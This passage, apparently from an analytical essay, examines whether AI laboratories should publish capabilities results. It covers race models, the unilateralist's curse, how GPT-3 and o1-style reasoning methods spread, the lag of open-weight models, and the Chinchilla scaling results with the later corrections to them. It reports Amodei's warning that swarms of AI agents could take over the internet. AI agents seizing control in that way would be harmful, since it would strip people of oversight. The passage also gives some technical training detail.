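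Strevens considers three possible effects of sharing information. It might raise each group's chance of ever succeeding, bring every group's discovery forward by the same amount of time, or shrink every waiting time by the same factor. None of these changes the race-clinching probabilities. Suppose Alder, working alone, would make a discovery in 8 months and Birch in 12. If sharing saves each group 3 months, they need 5 and 9. If it halves both times, they need 4 and 6. Alder still wins in both cases, and sooner than it would have without sharing.

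This result is good for ordinary science, and Strevens concludes that even selfish scientists should agree to share everything. It is much less welcome for a dangerous technology, because the same group makes the discovery, only sooner. Sharing can also shrink the leader's lead without changing the order. When sharing halves both waiting times, Alder's lead falls from four months to two, which leaves less time for the safety work that Bostrom's careful developer would have done with that lead.

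The result also fails if sharing helps one group more than the other. Suppose it saves Alder one month and Birch seven. Birch now wins, in five months to Alder's seven, so Alder has a reason to withhold its results, and Birch then has little reason to share its own. This case seems more realistic for AI, where a leader's results usually help its competitors more than theirs help the leader. Sharing safety results probably changes the order less, so competitors could share those with little disadvantage if they can tell them apart from capabilities results.

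In Remco Heesen's model, a scientist who completes one stage of a project can publish it for credit or hide it to get a head start on the next. If early stages earn at least as much credit relative to their difficulty as later ones, publishing at every stage is the only equilibrium. AI development probably violates that condition, because most of the money comes at the end, when there is a product to sell. Companies would then withhold intermediate results even if they had no safety concerns.

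### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every laboratory cared only about the common good, dangerous results would be published too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one of several people can take an action alone, the person who thinks most highly of it effectively decides for everyone, and that person is likely to be mistaken.

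Imagine ten laboratories that have all found the same result, which is in fact too dangerous to publish. Each judges the matter independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The probability that at least one publishes is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N = 1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

If each laboratory is independently right nine times out of ten, the chance that at least one is wrong is 27% with three laboratories and 88% with twenty. This holds even if no laboratory is reckless or selfish.

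Bostrom and colleagues analyse a model in which each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a 16% chance of mistaking the loss for a benefit. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%.

The 65% is probably too high for AI laboratories. Only those that have the result can publish it, and there may be just two or three. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, since they hire from one another and read the same papers. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance would be 10%.

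The curse has also affected research outside AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

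Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. A laboratory can ask what it should conclude if it is the only one in favour of publishing, and require a larger expected benefit before it publishes. Laboratories could also vote. If ten of them publish only when at least six agree, the chance of the mistake in the example falls from 65% to about 0.015%. But to vote on a result, the laboratories would first have to describe it to one another, and that disclosure may itself be in dispute. American microbiologists had an easier task in 1974 because they were deciding about a known line of work. They agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the moratorium held until they met at Asilomar the following February.

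Cautious organisations can suffer the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If a laboratory gives five reviewers a veto each, and each independently makes the mistake of objecting to 10% of harmless papers, it will withhold about 41% of its harmless papers.

One objection to the whole idea is that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied a disapproving majority. Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues, for example, would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action and observes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may simply remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They add that past societies were often too deferential, so the curse could have done good by counteracting that deference.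 They doubt that modern science, which rewards originality and being first, still needs this correction.

Armstrong argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that how much the curse matters depends on which institutions will check a decision afterwards. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because it will go through years of testing meant to catch such problems. Awareness of the curse matters most where society lacks such safeguards: rare but enormous disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Armstrong thought future AI would fall into all three categories.

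### What a laboratory can take back

Once a laboratory publishes a training method, no testing stage follows, and the laboratory cannot take the method back. If it withholds the method, it can still publish the following year. This difference can justify waiting even when publication looks good on balance.

Suppose a result has an 80% chance of being harmless, in which case publishing it now has a value of 10, and a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it has a value of −30. The expected value is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$, so publishing now is better than never publishing. But if waiting a year would reveal whether the result is dangerous, and would reduce the value of publishing a harmless one to 7, then waiting and publishing only if it is harmless has an expected value of $0.8 \times 7 = 5.6$.

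The advantage disappears if the laboratory learns nothing during the year. Withholding isn't perfectly reversible either. Other researchers lose the months they would have spent building on the result, and a laboratory that has grown used to secrecy may not go back to publishing. Bostrom made the point only conditionally, arguing that starting closed preserves an opportunity if switching from closed to open is easier than the reverse.

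### Objections and replies

However, Bostrom noted that almost 1% of the human population dies each year, so if advanced AI would greatly reduce the death rate, even a modest delay would lead to many deaths. He thought this could be a decisive reason not to delay for someone who cares mainly about people now alive, but much less so for someone who gives future generations equal weight, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever existing.

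However, the objection is weaker than it sounds, even if we count only people now alive. At most about 1% of them would die because of a one-year delay, so the delay is worth accepting if it reduces the chance of AI killing everybody by more than one percentage point. In the version of Soares's model with an uncertain date, a two-year delay reduces that chance by about seven percentage points, while about 2% of people now alive would die because of the delay. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is tiny, or that AI would protect humanity from engineered plagues and nuclear war, will reach a different answer.

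A second difficulty is that a wider lead helps only if the leader uses it well. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leading team uses its lead to work on safety because it understands the risk and wants to survive. A real company might use its lead to get further ahead. It might also misjudge its own character. Bostrom remarked that most groups will probably regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded, whether or not they are. He also saw an advantage in close competition, which would prevent any small group from easily keeping the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

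The best reply uses the arithmetic of the curse. Suppose each developer independently has a 20% chance of being careless. If one developer is far ahead, there is a 20% chance that a careless one builds the first dangerous system. If five are level at the front, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them is careless. This supports a wider lead as long as the leader is no more likely to be careless than a typical developer, so it won't reassure people who know who the leader is and distrust them.

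A more technical objection is that withholding methods could make progress more sudden. Suppose that laboratories' stock of chips doubles every year, and that new methods, if published, would also double what each chip can do every year. Effective computing power would then reach 64 times its starting level after three years. If nobody used the new methods during that time, it would reach only 8 times. If all the methods then came into use together, it would jump from 8 to 64, and society would have to adapt to three years of better methods in a few weeks. People call the unused potential an overhang, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made a similar worry part of his case for sharing.

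One commenter on Soares's note cared most about the time between people understanding roughly how to build AGI and the arrival of strongly superhuman AI. The commenter guessed that each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future, and suggested that keeping actual systems close to what is technically possible could help lengthen it. Another commenter asked why capabilities research would lengthen the period, since it might well bring the period's end forward as much as its beginning.

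The overhang objection is stronger against stopping research than against withholding it. A laboratory that keeps a method private normally continues to use it, so its systems improve steadily. Its rivals could still make a sudden jump if the method leaks, and the public could face one if the laboratory also keeps its models private.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Support for the second premise now extends beyond a few philosophers and safety researchers. In July 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI were among those who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing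 automated AI development.

One of them was EleutherAI's co-founder Leo Gao, who now works at OpenAI. He wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that no actor was willing to stop alone.

The heads of the companies followed on September 12. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", which is the argument from time almost word for word. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him the same day. Amodei also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

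These people know the technology unusually well, and many own shares in companies that would sell less if it stalled. Their agreement is good evidence that the industry now takes the premise seriously, and somewhat weaker evidence that the premise is true. But a slowdown that binds everyone also benefits whoever is ahead. Someone can also want governments to control the pace of the whole field without thinking that a single laboratory achieves much by withholding a paper.

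President Trump rejected the alarm, and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes him blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Some people who take the danger seriously also doubt parts of the premise. Several commenters on Soares's note expected AI to improve gradually enough for safety methods to keep pace. If they are right, a few months' difference in timing, or in anyone's lead, would matter much less.

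## How much a publication speeds up other developers

Even if faster progress and closer races are dangerous, a paper adds to the danger only if it gives other developers something they would otherwise have lacked for a while. The time they would have needed to get the result without help matters more than how useful it is.

The counterfactual effect of a publication is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose Birch would start using a method at time $t_1$ if Alder published it, and at a later time $t_0$ if Alder kept quiet. If Birch spends $S$ a month on training compute and the method has a compute-equivalent gain of $G$, the publication gives Birch extra computing worth roughly

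$$S\,(G-1)\,(t_0 - t_1)$$

If $S$ is \$100 million, a method that doubles efficiency and reaches Birch one month early is worth \$100 million, while a method that multiplies efficiency by only 1.3 but reaches Birch a year early is worth \$360 million.

Birch could get the method by $t_0$ without inventing it, by hiring one of Alder's engineers, working the method out from Alder's product, or reading about it in a third laboratory's paper. Suppose six other laboratories are looking for the method, and each has a constant monthly chance of finding it, so that each would take 24 months on average if working alone. The first of them will find it after 24/6 = 4 months on average. If only three of the six would publish it, the method becomes public after 24/3 = 8 months on average. Withholding the method then delays the others by at most eight months on average, rather than the 24 months each would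 need alone.

Nobody can observe $t_0$ because it is counterfactual. We can only study how past results spread and estimate what would have happened otherwise.

### How GPT-3 spread

The most detailed attempt is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier of how models like GPT-3 spread from OpenAI to other developers. Cottier spent about 500 hours on case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. He used public sources and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. For each model, he recorded what the developer published, what the model cost and what delayed the project. He then estimated how long the project would have taken with more or less help from others' publications.

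OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, though it waited another year to publish. Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeeded in May 2022 with OPT-175B. The main obstacle for most developers was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. Ideas were a minor obstacle, since most were public. Cottier estimated the total computing cost of GPT-3, including experiments, at \$49 million, and that of OPT-175B at \$6 million. Much of the saving came from newer chips.

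Google and DeepMind, by contrast, already had the chips, the data and the engineers. They lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful and that making it bigger would improve it so predictably. Cottier thought that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 paper and the scaling laws behind it, about six months would have passed before anyone else discovered either. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that colleagues there had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 gave the organisation an extra push. This account fits a delay of months better than one of years.

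| Information | Who benefits | Best estimate of the benefit | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and scaling-law papers | Whoever would have found the result next | 6 months | 1–18 months |
| Training settings | Anyone replicating the model | 8% of the compute | 1–20% |
| Training code, had it been public | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| Training code, had it been public | Meta | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
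| Training data and the code to prepare it, had they been public | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |

Cottier derived the 8% from a conversation with a researcher at an industry laboratory, who told him that finding good settings takes perhaps 10% of a project's compute. He averaged this with his own, higher guess and got 16%. He then halved that as a guess at the counterfactual effect, because a replicator without OpenAI's settings could have started from those of some other published model.

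All of these estimates come from one researcher, Cottier, who warned that many of his figures could be several times too high or too low, that his cases all came from one narrow field, and that many of his conclusions rested on argument and intuition. He estimated in one place that copying GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI a month, and in another that it saved two weeks. He also estimated how much earlier than expected GPT-3 arrived. He got 25 months from the average trend in training compute, 2 months from the same trend with an allowance for unusually large models, and 12 months from an expert's offhand remark. His weighted average was 11 months, but with inputs that far apart it could easily have been 5 or 20.

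Cottier's ranking is more convincing than his numbers. He wanted developers to worry most about disclosing new methods and least about disclosing training code. Like Birch, the leading laboratories have their own code, and he was 90% confident that code released a year late brought forward their new models by no more than a month. The groups that gain more from released code are unlikely to overtake anyone. A new insight can change how a leading laboratory spends its whole budget, and it is useful the day it appears. His example was the Chinchilla paper's finding, which he thought cut the compute needed for a model like GPT-3 to about a third. He acknowledged that promptly released code would matter more if it contained an efficiency trick that even the leading laboratories lacked.

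Small disclosures also add up, in what Cottier called a "diffusion cascade". OPT-175B, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and the open model BLOOM all used Megatron-LM, training software that the chip maker Nvidia had released. Other groups contributed data sets, smaller models and tips on splitting the work between chips. Removing any one of these might have delayed a replicator by a few weeks, but removing all of them might have stopped the smaller projects. A laboratory that assesses its papers one at a time could therefore correctly find that each has a negligible effect and still, together with its peers, speed up the field a great deal.

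His study also gives some support for delaying publication. He estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, and he thought both delays had significantly slowed the spread of such models. But he found that publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up their spread the most. Excitement surged some time after the paper came out, when people began posting examples from OpenAI's paid service. A company that withholds its papers but advertises its products may therefore be revealing what helps other developers most.

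### Cottier's forecasts

Because capabilities were becoming more valuable, Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers would become more closed on average, and they have. He was 65% confident that Google would release fewer of its best language models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index were all closed, and the next four were open.

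He also expected groups without access to the best models to resent being excluded, and he was 70% confident that for the next five years at least one developer would both stay within a year of the leaders and want to spread the technology. This has held up too, but mostly through developers other than Meta, the candidate he named. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of important open-weight releases, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The timeline begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, but every release it lists from December 2024 to August 2026 is Chinese, except one from OpenAI.

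Cottier thought it more likely than not that after five years the leading developers would be too far ahead for others to copy, or that the developers deliberately releasing models would have decided that doing so was too dangerous. As of December 2026, with a year of the forecast left, neither has happened.

His study looked at four ways a capability can spread: publication, replication, small improvements on existing work, and independent discovery. He left out leaks and theft because they did not seem to have mattered so far. The study did not list training a model on a competitor's outputs, which has since become one of the most disputed routes.

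### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how to build it. It did say that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's successful attempts, and that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time working on each answer. Competitors therefore learned that such a model was possible, how well it worked and which family of methods to explore. OpenAI withheld the settings and the code, and hid the model's raw working from users.

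In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, with its weights and a paper on the method. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 was 130 days behind the closed models on release, a gap that begins on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

DeepSeek's method turned out to be fairly simple. The company began with its own general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. To make an experimental version called R1-Zero, it gave this model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, the rewards came from fixed rules: whether the answer matched or the code ran, and whether the model had laid out its working in the required format. No person wrote examples of good reasoning for it to copy. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and training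 made each answer more or less likely according to its score relative to the group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right and earn a reward of 1, each right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek fixed this in the final model by first training on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then had the model generate many answers and trained it on the good ones, along with material unrelated to reasoning. A last round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less likely to do harm.

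The announcement of o1 probably helped DeepSeek, though nobody outside the company knows how much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's success persuades others that they can do it too, so they pour effort into it. Several companies followed o1 within months. Epoch AI also passes on a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must have had nearly everything in place already, and needed little more than confirmation that it was worth doing. (OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true interval between the two companies was longer.)

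DeepSeek also did much of the work independently. It had its own base model, and it had introduced its scoring method, called GRPO, early in 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1. Rewarding a model for right answers in mathematics is also a familiar idea, but it was unclear whether it would work so well at scale until o1 showed that it did.

It is hardest to tell how much competitors' outputs contributed. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of the words and phrases each model overuses, which may indicate that DeepSeek trained on text from OpenAI's models and later switched to Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this analysis. Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers. Such text could have improved the base model or the readable examples. It is less likely to explain the reasoning ability itself, since OpenAI hid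 o1's reasoning and R1-Zero learned from rule-based rewards. Epoch AI also points out that a model usually needs its own large-scale trial and error to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

DeepSeek had a comparable model 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, so publishing the full method that September could have sped DeepSeek up by at most 130 days. The actual gain would have been smaller, because DeepSeek would still have had to train the model. The dates set no such limit on the effect of the announcement itself. If OpenAI had neither announced nor sold its model, DeepSeek might have taken a few months longer, or a few years.

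DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a similar case from outside language modelling. After DeepMind had shown its results and outlined its design, a small academic team built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months, and published it on the same day that DeepMind published the full details. Epoch AI puts RoseTTAFold at about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, and AlphaFold 2 at about 90%. The outline helped the academics reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the missing details presumably explain some of the remaining gap.

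### How far open-weight models trail

Leading laboratories now disclose little about their training methods, so how quickly others catch up is some evidence of how fast capabilities spread without papers. Open-weight models are the easiest to track. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026, the gap was 64 days at its release on November 4. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

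Other groups have measured the lag in other ways. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects results from a general index that combines many tests, and from a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly in photographs. Mozilla, which favours openness, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), both looked at hacking skills. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 both on hacking and overall.

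| Who measured | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General (Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026) | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General (average from January to May 2026) | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General (GLM-5.2) | 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | 7 months |

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Some developers may be training for the public tests, which would make their models seem less far behind than they are. The lags are also counted from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private,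 so followers could be further behind the frontier than these figures suggest.

Even so, the lag is much shorter than it was for GPT-3, which had no open equal for about two years. It shrank while the leading developers were publishing less, so their papers can't be the main factor. Many more well-funded developers are now following the leaders. They often publish their methods, which lets them learn from one another, although Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full recipe for its training data.

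The lag has too many causes to show that withholding is pointless. Differences in computing power lengthen it. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of the leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Researchers shorten the lag by changing employers and gossiping, and companies shorten it by studying one another's products, reading the papers that do appear and training on one another's outputs.

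A rough calculation shows why knowing the leader's methods cannot alone explain so short a lag. Suppose better chips and better methods together multiply the leader's effective compute by ten every year. A follower with a tenth of the chips and the same methods would then be 12 months behind. If it is only 4 months behind, its effective compute is smaller by a factor of $10^{4/12}$, or about 2.2. It must then be getting about 4.6 times as much out of each chip as the leader does, whereas knowing all the leader's methods would only make it equally efficient.

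Training on the leader's outputs could make up much of the difference. Epoch AI guesses that it can make a follower's compute go several times further, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold gap. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude. By comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. A publication policy can't prevent this kind of training, because the text comes from a product on sale. Talent and resources also matter. According to a podcast from Brookings, an American think tank, the Chinese model Kimi K3 came too close to the best American models for copying outputs to be the whole explanation.

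A case from 2026 helps to separate these causes. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could turn software flaws into working attacks without human help, and gave access only to selected partners. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, had a similar ability. Zhipu had no paper to follow and presumably few of Mythos's outputs to train on. AISI had also seen a jump of similar size that April from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The ability was evidently within reach of several companies, so leaving the method out of a paper would not have kept the ability scarce for long.

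The lag also limits how much followers could gain from more openness. If they are four months behind, publishing everything could move them forward by about four months, at which point they would have caught up with the leaders. But the leaders could learn from each other too, and the lag doesn't limit how much. If OpenAI published a method and Google immediately used it, the whole frontier might move forward while the lag stayed the same.

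### When a publication makes a large difference

A publication is most likely to have a large effect when the result is surprising, cheap to use and far from rediscovery. Lacking any one of these limits the effect. When a technique surprises nobody, another developer is usually already testing it. GPT-3 was surprising but very expensive to copy, so for two years it mainly influenced companies that could already afford the chips. The o1 method was cheap enough that DeepSeek trained R1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate, but several companies were already close to finding the method themselves.

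Surprise is the easiest of these factors to check. Before a laboratory runs an experiment, it can ask a few researchers who don't know about the work to predict the outcome. If most of them expect it to succeed, rivals probably do too. Cost is harder for a rich company to judge, because it may consider a \$3 million search for good settings cheap.

How soon others would rediscover a result is the hardest factor to estimate. A laboratory's excitement about the result is a poor guide, but its records may be a better one. A laboratory that has kept results private for several years can compare the date it found each one with the date somebody else published it. If half of them appeared elsewhere within five months, five months is a reasonable first guess for the next result. The laboratory should also count the results that nobody has published yet. Leaving them out would make rediscovery look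 faster than it is, and they include the results for which withholding has made the most difference.

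## The Chinchilla paper: what it showed and whether it should have been published

In March 2022 DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), which showed that the leading laboratories, including DeepMind, had been making their language models too large and training them on too little text. The result surprised most of the field, and a rival could apply it by changing two numbers in the plan for its next training run. Whether publishing it did more harm or good depends largely on how soon rivals would have found it themselves, and people still disagree about that.

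### How to divide a training budget

A laboratory usually knows in advance how many chips it can use and for how long, which fixes its training compute $C$. Because $C \approx 6ND$, doubling the number of parameters $N$ halves the number of tokens $D$ the model can train on with that compute.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to make models larger. Given ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger but training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, for example, had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on slightly less text.

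Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with a formula that separates the effects of size and text:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because what a person will write next isn't fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from its limited amount of training text.

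Suppose a laboratory makes its model 1% smaller and trains it on 1% more text. The second term grows by about $\alpha$ percent and the third shrinks by about $\beta$ percent. At the best division of the budget, these two changes cancel out:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Combining this with $C = 6ND$ shows how size and text should grow with the budget:

$$N \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

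If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the exponents for model size and text are both one half, and a laboratory with 100 times the compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponents, 0.73 for size and 0.27 for text, the same laboratory would train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text.

### Three ways of estimating the exponents

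DeepMind's team trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and analysed them in three ways.

The Chinchilla researchers first trained models of fixed sizes, each for four different lengths of time. For each amount of compute, they identified the run with the lowest loss, then fitted a curve to the model sizes of those runs.

The researchers also set nine compute budgets and, for each one, trained models ranging from small ones on a lot of text to large ones on less. When plotted against model size, the losses for each budget formed a U-shaped curve, with the best size at its lowest point. This is the easiest of the three analyses to check by eye, because it doesn't rely on any formula for the loss.

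Finally, they fitted the formula above to the final losses from all of these runs and calculated the best division from its constants.

| Method | Exponent for size | Exponent for text |
|---|---|---|
| Best run at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 0.27 |

All three methods suggest that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. The usual rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. The fixed-budget method also gave roughly equal exponents for the two on a dataset of web pages and on one of computer code.

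Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's team had gone wrong mainly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all its runs, so the losses it measured partway through a run looked worse than they would have if the schedule had been set to end there. Most of the Kaplan team's models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

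In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and traced the gap to three causes: Kaplan's team had left out the computation in the model's last layer, used too long a warm-up phase at the start of training, and not tuned the training settings to each model's size. Correcting these made the result closely match DeepMind's, even without lowering the learning rate during training.

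### Chinchilla against Gopher

The small experiments predicted that Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, was about four times too large for the compute used to train it. To test this, DeepMind used roughly the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of Gopher's 300 billion.

Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Professional-level forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023, more than a year later, would be 63.4%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher averaged 54.4%.

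Chinchilla also needed only a quarter as much computation as Gopher to run. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so Gopher would need $5.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations to produce a trillion tokens, about as many as its training took.

The comparison is imperfect. Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), split text into tokens slightly differently, and stored its parameters more precisely. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new optimiser and the extra precision on a model with 680 million parameters, and those changes alone clearly improved it. They also warned that four times as much training text is more likely to include some test material. And because training at this scale is so expensive, they had only one pair of large models to compare. Still, the scores fit the predictions from hundreds of smaller runs,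 and the minor changes are unlikely to explain all of such a large improvement.

### Errors in the published formula

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that the Chinchilla paper's fitted formula was wrong. Without DeepMind's data, they reconstructed about 240 of the training runs from a chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla itself.

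Part of the problem was that DeepMind had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the text of the paper, which makes a large difference when the formula raises hundreds of billions of tokens to that power. The other cause, which DeepMind's researchers confirmed, was that the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The average was so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. This also made the results look far too certain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

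The corrected formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other methods. Its constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another discrepancy in the Chinchilla paper, whose model sizes differed by up to 15.2% from the sizes a standard calculation gives for the same designs. They repeated the analysis with each version of the sizes and got about 20 tokens per parameter every time.

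A rival that trusted the faulty formula wouldn't have lost much. For Gopher's compute budget, the optimal size under that formula was 40 billion parameters, trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens. According to the corrected formula, training that model would have wasted only about a tenth of the compute, because for a fixed budget, loss changes little with model size near the optimum. The paper's central finding was right, and rivals could use it as soon as it was published.

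### One budget under both recipes

Hoffmann and colleagues worked out both recipes for a budget of $10^{21}$ operations. Kaplan's called for 4.68 billion parameters and theirs for 2.86 billion. Dividing the budget by $6N$ gives the tokens:

$$\frac{10^{21}}{6 \times 4.68 \times 10^{9}} \approx 36 \text{ billion}, \qquad \frac{10^{21}}{6 \times 2.86 \times 10^{9}} \approx 58 \text{ billion}$$

They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

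Gopher's budget of $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ operations was 576 times larger. At that scale, the two recipes give very different model sizes, because size grows as compute to the power 0.73 in one and 0.50 in the other. The losses in the table come from the corrected formula.

| Budget (operations) | Recipe | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | Kaplan | 4.68 billion | 36 billion | 2.314 |
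| $10^{21}$ | Chinchilla | 2.86 billion | 58 billion | 2.306 |
| $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ | Kaplan | 485 billion | 198 billion | 2.013 |
| $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ | Chinchilla | 69 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |

A difference of 0.039 in loss is more significant than it looks, because even the best model can't get below 1.8172 and further improvements take a lot of compute. At the smaller budget, the Chinchilla recipe could match the Kaplan model's loss with about 10% less compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1. At Gopher's budget, the gain is about 3.4.

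### What the saving was worth

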